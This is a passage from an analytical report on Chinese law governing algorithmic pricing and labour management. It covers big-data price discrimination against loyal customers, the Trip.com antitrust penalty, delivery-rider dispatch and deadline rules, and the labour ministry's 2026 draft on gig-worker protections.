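The 20 yuan price difference between the new and the ordinary user is probably lawful. This is interpretation, since Article 21 doesn't mention introductory offers, but the antitrust guidelines, Shanghai's list and the 2024 unfair competition rule all accept them for a reasonable period, which none of them defines. If the site publishes the coupon's conditions, as the 2024–25 campaign required, the ordinary user can find out about the difference, so the coupon is unlikely to fail the secrecy test. A "first-order" coupon that the site kept giving to people who compare prices would be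 harder to justify as an introductory offer.

The 50 yuan price difference between the ordinary and the loyal user is much harder to defend. It meets most of the conditions in Article 21, because an algorithm used trading habits to set different prices for consumers. Whether the difference is "unreasonable" is open to interpretation, although Shanghai's list counts against the site. Article 15 of the pricing rules doesn't require that judgment. It covers pricing based on willingness to pay, so the site breaches it if the loyal user didn't know about the difference, unless loyalty itself somehow makes the trading conditions unequal.

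The 70-yuan difference between the new user's price and the loyal user's combines the coupon and the mark-up, and the site has to justify only the mark-up. It couldn't avoid the ban by listing the room at 550 yuan for everyone and sending the ordinary user a 50-yuan coupon for reasons it kept secret, because Article 21 covers trading terms in general and the loyal user would still pay 50 yuan more.

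If the site made 10,000 such bookings, its illegal gains would be 500,000 yuan on the simplest count. The Provisions alone would impose no fine, but under the Consumer Protection Law the fine could range from 500,000 to 5 million yuan, on top of confiscation.

### Why customers struggle to prove it

The example is easy to judge because all three prices are known. A real customer sees only one price. A friend who looks a minute later may see another because someone has booked the last cheap room, a promotion has ended or the friend has a coupon. Guangming Daily pointed out in October 2026 that detailed profiling makes differential pricing even harder to spot.

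According to 听风译码, a customer who sues normally has to prove that the platform based the price on a profile, that it had no good reason and that the customer lost money. The platform can treat the pricing model as a trade secret. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law shifts part of the burden of proof to the company, which must show that it was not at fault if its handling of personal data causes harm. The customer still has to show that a profile affected the price, and courts have rarely tested how much the article helps.

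Tests with paired accounts can help show whether a platform sets prices according to a consumer's profile. The two accounts differ in one respect, such as years of bookings. A tester uses both to search for the same room at the same moment, from the same place and on the same model of phone. The tester records both screens, including coupons and the final price at checkout, and repeats the search for many hotels. A second pair of accounts with identical histories shows how often prices differ by chance. If the account with the longer booking history pays more in 40 of 100 searches and the identical accounts differ in only 5, changes in room availability are unlikely to explain the gap. Repeating the test with one account on two different phones would isolate the effect of the device.

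Even a good test shows only that prices differ and which characteristic correlates with the difference. An inspector needs the model and the booking records to learn why. Article 17 of the Provisions might also help, because it requires a company to explain an algorithm that has a major influence on a user's interests, and the company can be fined under the Provisions for refusing. It is doubtful that a 50 yuan difference in the price of a hotel room counts as a major influence.

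Surveys are much weaker evidence than paired tests. A team at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that more than 60% of users of online travel platforms suspected they had been victims of the practice, and a survey by Beijing's consumer association found that more than half of respondents said they had been. Both figures come from 听风译码. People rarely see anyone else's price, so they can't know whether they were charged more, and the figures are better evidence of distrust than of pricing. That distrust dates back to at least November 2020, when 73% of respondents to a survey by the Nandu newspaper's antitrust researchers opposed the practice, according to a Chinese legal commentary published in English by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only 20% named it as their main concern, while 50% named the misuse of personal data.

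Many press stories don't test for the practice either. 听风译码 opens with a traveller who found a room in Japan for about 7,000 yuan on Ctrip and paid 4,000 at the hotel's front desk. The gap could come from an intermediary's mark-up that every Ctrip customer would have paid. According to another report, a supermarket on the shopping site Tmall charged paying members 74.63 yuan for an item that cost other users 62.80. This is more relevant because it compares two groups of customers, but a coupon or a price change between the two purchases could also explain the difference.

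### Cases without Article 21

No published penalty decision or court judgment appears to cite Article 21. The best-known lawsuit, from 2020, predates it. Hu, a top-tier Ctrip member in Shaoxing, had paid more than twice the hotel's own listed price for a room. The court ordered Ctrip to refund her and pay triple compensation for price fraud, but didn't rule on whether an algorithm had singled her out. Her evidence, like the story from Japan, compared the platform's price with the hotel's.

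Market regulators do punish dishonest prices that everyone can see. 中新经纬's *划线价格9999元商品售价199元，5起打击劣质低价典型案例公布* (2026) reports that Qingdao's regulator fined a travel agency 50,000 yuan under the Price Law for advertising tours at 199 and 1,600 yuan next to a crossed-out price of 9,999 yuan. It also reports that regulators in Guangyuan caught 23 hotels using unsupported reference prices over the Spring Festival. An inspector can prove such a case with a screenshot and the previous week's sales records. Personalised prices leave no equivalent public trace, which probably explains much of the lack of reported cases under Article 21.

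SAMR imposed a 5.179 billion yuan penalty on Trip.com Group, which runs Ctrip, after complaints that the company forced unfair terms on hotels and interfered with their prices, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). Some Chinese coverage also gave big-data pricing as a cause, but the penalty was not for unreasonable price differences between consumers. The company's stock exchange notice, summarised by Zhitongcaijing (2026), cites the Anti-Monopoly Law's bans on exclusive dealing and unreasonable trading terms, but not the separate ban on treating equivalent customers differently.

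The decision did concern algorithms and prices, but it dealt with Trip.com's treatment of hotels. Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026) describes how Trip.com kept some hotels off rival platforms and required others to give it the lowest price on the internet. Its automated tools monitored competing sites and sometimes cut hotels' prices without their consent. In the short term, this often made rooms cheaper for travellers. Trip.com argued that this benefited consumers, and SAMR replied that short-term prices were not the only measure of consumer welfare.

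Three days after the decision, Shanghai's consumer council called on Trip.com to stop raising prices according to membership level, spending power or device, and to pay customers three times any unjustified difference within 24 hours of confirming it. SAMR had not ordered this remedy. Trip.com had announced 19 corrective measures on the day of the penalty. In one of them, it promised to guard against big-data pricing, but it included no outside audit or way for customers to check.

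The Trip.com case could still make a later case about consumers easier. SAMR found that Trip.com had held more than half of the market for online hotel booking services since 2020, which would help greatly in proving dominance again. Its investigators also examined algorithm code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, which shows that they can inspect a pricing system in detail. In September SAMR and other departments told hotel-booking platforms to check their own conduct against the decision, as 马 (2026) reports in *罚了携程51亿后，市场监管总局又盯上了这杆秤*. However, a platform that checked only for the abuses in that decision would look at its contracts with hotels and the tools that change their prices, and could leave its treatment of loyal customers unchanged.

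## The duties owed to workers managed by algorithm

Article 20 of the Provisions applies to companies whose algorithms assign work to people such as ride-hailing drivers and China's more than 10 million delivery riders. It requires these companies to protect workers' pay and rest and to run sound dispatch algorithms.

### How an order reaches a rider

*技术进步驱动下平台企业治理模式转变及其对劳动力福利影响的研究* (李泓孛, 张丹丹 and 付欲晓, 2025) describes how delivery platforms assign orders. The software groups orders that are close together, then looks for a suitable rider. It mainly considers each rider's location, current number of orders and likelihood of being late, but also whether the rider knows the area and whether the trip fits their route. A full-time rider attached to a local station may carry between 4 and 13 orders at once.

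The platform sets the delivery deadline by estimating how long the restaurant will take to cook, how long the rider will need to reach the restaurant and then the customer, and how long the handover will take. It adjusts the total for traffic, weather and time of day.

Pay consists of a base fee, a supplement for difficult orders and bonuses. At one Beijing station in late 2024, the base fee was 7.5 yuan for each of the first 500 orders in a month and 8 yuan after that, so a rider with 600 orders earned 4,550 yuan before supplements and bonuses.

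Lateness can cost a rider money directly or through complaints. In the Peking University team's data, customers complained about 41.3% of late orders but only 0.23% of punctual ones. Riders also have ranks based on how much and how well they deliver, and they told the team that higher ranks bring more orders. The software also adjusts to refusals, so a rider who turns down long trips for a week because of illness will get fewer offers of them, and the offers take time to recover.

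Speeding also shortens later deadlines, a problem that Shanghai's agencies tackled during the 2024–25 campaign. Real systems are more complicated, but suppose a platform sets the deadline for a trip at the average time of ten riders. Six obey the traffic rules and take 34 minutes, while four run red lights and take 24. The deadline is then 30 minutes, and the six careful riders are late. If three of them start running lights too, the average falls to 27 minutes, and the remaining three are seven minutes late instead of four.

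### From a magazine article to Article 20

The magazine Renwu (人物) made the problem famous on 8 September 2020 with a long article, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* reprints passages from an English translation. The longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. One Shanghai rider estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver daily.

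On 26 July 2021, seven bodies led by SAMR issued guidance on delivery riders. According to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), it told platforms to ensure that riders doing normal work earn at least the local minimum wage, to relax delivery deadlines and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. The guidance told platforms to set targets by "taking the middle" (算法取中) instead, but gave no formula for doing so.

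Other parts of the guidance were more specific. After four hours of continuous deliveries, the platform should warn the rider about fatigue and send no new orders for 20 minutes. It should normally settle disputes over unavoidable lateness within 24 hours. Although the guidance wasn't binding, Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value over two days, which the media attributed both to the guidance and to wider pressure on Chinese technology companies.

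CAC's draft of the Provisions followed a month later and already contained the worker article. The article's wording probably came from separate guidance on platform work in general, which eight bodies led by the labour ministry had also issued in July 2021. That guidance listed the rules and algorithms that companies should improve, including those on order distribution, the composition and payment of wages, working hours, and rewards and penalties. Article 20 lists the same four subjects in the same order. The drafters left out piece rates and platforms' commissions, which were also on the list, and the duty to consult unions or workers' representatives.

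### What Article 20 leaves open

Article 20 does not depend on an employment contract, so a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that its riders are self-employed. But the duty on pay is harder to apply where the platform uses contractors, because full-time station riders usually work for logistics companies, and these companies, not the platform, set their pay.

The article sets no minimum fee, maximum shift or shortest permissible deadline, and it gives workers no explicit right to an explanation or to human review. A rider whose account has been blocked would have to make the case under rules written for users in general. The rider could try invoking the duty to explain in Article 17 of the Provisions. The personal information law goes further and lets people refuse a fully automated decision that has a major influence on their interests.

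Enforcement is the bigger problem. The referral clause leaves the penalties for breaching Article 20 to other laws, and the labour ministry did not sign the Provisions. SAMR did, but it can examine only how a platform competes and treats its customers, while labour inspectors normally handle unpaid wages and excessive hours. Those inspectors mainly apply laws that assume an employment relationship, which many riders do not have. A dispatch algorithm that leaves riders no time to rest could therefore breach Article 20 without any agency having an obvious penalty to impose.

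### The 15 km/h standard

SAMR eventually addressed delivery times through a national standard for delivery platforms, published in December 2025. The standard is only recommended, but Meituan, JD and Taobao immediately promised to follow it. Cheng (2025), in *New rules for food delivery sector*, reports that algorithms should assume an average electric-bike speed of no more than 15 km/h, whereas some platforms had used the upper limit of 25 km/h. They should also allow for road conditions, weather, buildings without lifts and the number of orders a rider is carrying.

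A 3 km trip takes 12 minutes at 15 km/h and 7.2 minutes at 25 km/h, so the standard adds nearly five minutes of riding time. It does not set a minimum time for the whole delivery.

A 2023 industry code in Shanghai sets such a minimum. Platforms should allow at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026). For a 3 km trip, that leaves 18 minutes for reaching the restaurant, waiting for the food and getting it to the customer's door. If the rider starts 1 km from the restaurant, getting there takes four of those minutes. A slow kitchen or a second order could easily use up the rest.

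The Shanghai minimum would have helped a rider in the Renwu article who had 20 minutes for a 1 km delivery. But it permits a 30-minute deadline for a full 3 km, which is shorter than the 38-minute limit that Renwu criticised. The regulator says the city's main platforms give riders at least 30 minutes for nearby deliveries.

The same reply shows how little a market regulator can do about a platform that advertises extreme speed. The regulator can treat the claim as false advertising if the platform can't keep its promise, but the claim is lawful if the platform usually delivers on time, even when riders have to hurry. The regulator added that no national or local law sets a delivery time. It preferred to work through industry codes because legislation would take too long.

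### Changes on the platforms

Delivery windows and the end of most fines for lateness have changed some of the practices that Renwu described. The timer that stops at red lights, first introduced in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026, goes further. The app there shows riders how long they have waited and how much time it has added to the deadline. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that Meituan, Taobao and JD later promised trials in parts of Beijing. A Suzhou rider told Xinhua that riders no longer needed to run red lights. This is encouraging, but it is one rider's account, and Xinhua gives no accident figures.

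Taobao's and Meituan's limits on working time are looser than the 2021 guidance, in which SAMR and its partners asked for a 20-minute pause after four hours. Taobao reminds riders to rest after four hours of continuous deliveries, but forces them offline for 20 minutes only after 11 hours. Meituan forces riders offline after 12 hours of deliveries in a day.

Meituan's figures suggest that few riders reach its limit. *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (姜雨晴 and 甘皙, 2026) reports that on an average day, 0.54% of them are forced offline, and riders spend five to six hours making deliveries. One rider interviewed for the article had hit the limit more than 200 times in little over a year. The average includes people who deliver only occasionally, so it is a poor guide to full-time riders. The limit covers only time with an order in hand on Meituan, and a rider can continue on another platform.

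In a 2018 survey cited by Pekingnology, Beijing riders worked 11.4 hours a day. Comparing this figure with Meituan's average does not show that hours have halved, because the survey covered one city and may have reached mostly full-time riders.

The Peking University study is larger, using a sample of orders from five cities between August 2023 and July 2024 and surveys of more than 30,000 riders in late 2024. All the data comes from after Article 20 took effect and before SAMR's standard, so it can't measure the effect of either. The platform also helped with the fieldwork, analysis and writing.

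Women in the study reported earning 27.4% less a month than men. The study found no discrimination by the algorithm and attributed about 45% of the gap to women delivering fewer orders a day. But the algorithm helps decide how many orders a rider gets, so this explanation doesn't rule out bias in dispatch. The study also warns that the software may learn that women rarely work evenings and stop offering evening orders even to women who want them.

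刘勇, 张瑞祺 and 周绍东 (2026) are more critical in *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, a field study of ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurse" their accounts, working in ways that keep their standing with the algorithm high, but that their earnings don't keep up with their effort. The study covers drivers, not delivery riders, and has no baseline from before the Provisions, but it suggests that workers still adapt to the software to their own detriment. A stronger test would compare accidents and earnings before and after July 2026 in the parts of Suzhou with the red-light pause and in similar districts without it.

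Riders still face penalties, although fines for lateness have ended. Meituan gives riders a safety score based on traffic violations, accidents and service, and a low score can reduce the orders they receive, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). The score gives riders a reason to ride safely, but a loss of orders is harder for them to see and challenge than a fine.

Some fines also remain. 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan who arrived at a restaurant that was open but not accepting delivery orders. When he cancelled the order, the platform fined him 50 yuan, then rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the restaurant's details.

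### The labour ministry's draft

In 2026 the authorities began to add details missing from Article 20. Trial guidance in March covered negotiations between platforms and workers over algorithms. MLex's *China targets platform algorithms, unfair commissions to boost gig worker protections* (2026) reports that on 26 April the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines calling for tighter oversight of algorithms and curbs on unfair fees. The two offices also asked platforms to listen to unions and workers' representatives before changing how they assign orders, set prices or estimate delivery times.

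The labour ministry published a much more detailed draft on 8 October. It would cover people whom a platform manages but does not employ in the full legal sense. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) describes the 54-article draft as the first ministerial regulation specifically for such workers. The comment period ended on 8 November, and the rules will bind platforms only once the ministry and its partners issue a final version.

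The table compares the ministry's draft, *新就业形态劳动者权益保障办法（征求意见稿）* (2026), with the earlier texts.

| Subject | SAMR-led guidance, July 2021 | Article 20 of the Provisions | Labour ministry's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage for normal work | Protects pay, no amount | At least the minimum wage, allowing for the cost of workers' own equipment |
| Rest | No new orders for 20 minutes after 4 hours | Protects rest, no hours | "Appropriate" rest after 4 hours; companies set and publish maximum hours |
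| Targets | No "strictest algorithm", looser deadlines | Sound algorithms | No use of clearly abnormal or rule-breaking data for general targets |
| Changes to rules | Advance notice, consultation | Nothing specific | Consultation, then at least 7 days' notice |
| Explanation | Workers' right to know, supported by unions | Nothing specific | Principles, factors, purpose and main workings |
| Human review | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Before suspending orders, blocking an account or demanding large compensation, except in major public emergencies |

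The rule on data would deal directly with the loop in the ten-rider example. Setting the deadline by the median trip might not be enough, because the median falls from 34 minutes to 24 once seven of the ten riders run red lights. Removing the dangerous trips from the data keeps the deadline at 34 minutes however many riders break the law, but the platform would need to know which trips involved a violation.

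The draft would also help by requiring contractors to object to unreasonable platform rules or share liability for the harm, as 赵晨熙 (2026) explains in *以人为本助力劳动者走出算法之“困”*. The Henan rider would probably gain less, because a 50 yuan fine is unlikely to count as a major decision that needs human review in advance. But he could object afterwards, and 张晓洁 (2026) of Xinhua reports in *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* that a person would have to reply within 48 hours.

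Under Article 5 of the draft, labour, health and safety authorities would police working conditions, and CAC would lead on algorithms. Market regulators would supervise business conduct and urge companies to meet their duties to workers. SAMR might gain a larger role under the revision of the E-Commerce Law proposed in July 2026. Caixin Global presented the revision as partly intended to protect gig workers. Market regulators already enforce much of that law, so they could also enforce any new duties to workers.

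### Doubts about the draft

Hong Guibin, a Shanghai lawyer, told 财经杂志 that the draft would test regulators' abilities, especially with platforms that operate across many regions. Hong also expects workers to struggle to get evidence, because platforms often freeze their accounts when they leave. But companies would have to keep work records for at least two years after a worker leaves. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, takes this to mean that they would have to produce the evidence during that time, according to 张宏 (2026) in 每日经济新闻. This would help a rider prove hours worked or fees earned, but it would help less with a claim of unfair dispatch, which also requires other riders' records.

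Other scholars want more precise rules. 刘嫚 (2026), in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？*, reports calls for standards on when riders may refuse orders without penalty and how platforms should correct wrong distances, for example when a road is closed. Shen thinks too much detail would be a mistake. He wants regulators to give workers transparency, explanations and a chance to negotiate, without defining a good algorithm or holding back innovation. He adds that the Provisions and the March guidance already regulate algorithms. That is a weak reason for leaving out numbers, because Article 20 has none either. Workers could negotiate them, but only if their representatives have enough bargaining power.

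李干 and 董保华 object to the whole approach in *构建和谐劳动关系的再反思* (2026), which appeared before the draft. They argue that platform work rests on choice and that imposing labour-law duties is not the only or best way to improve it. They prefer better support for workers outside the company and serious antitrust enforcement, which would give SAMR a larger role. Huang Kun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security Sciences, told Yicai Global that the draft preserves flexibility while making responsibilities clearer (*China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, 2026). The draft also excludes people who genuinely run their own business through a platform.

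Antitrust cases can help workers, as the lower commissions at Huolala show. But more competition between delivery platforms can also lead them to promise customers faster deliveries, which riders then have to make.
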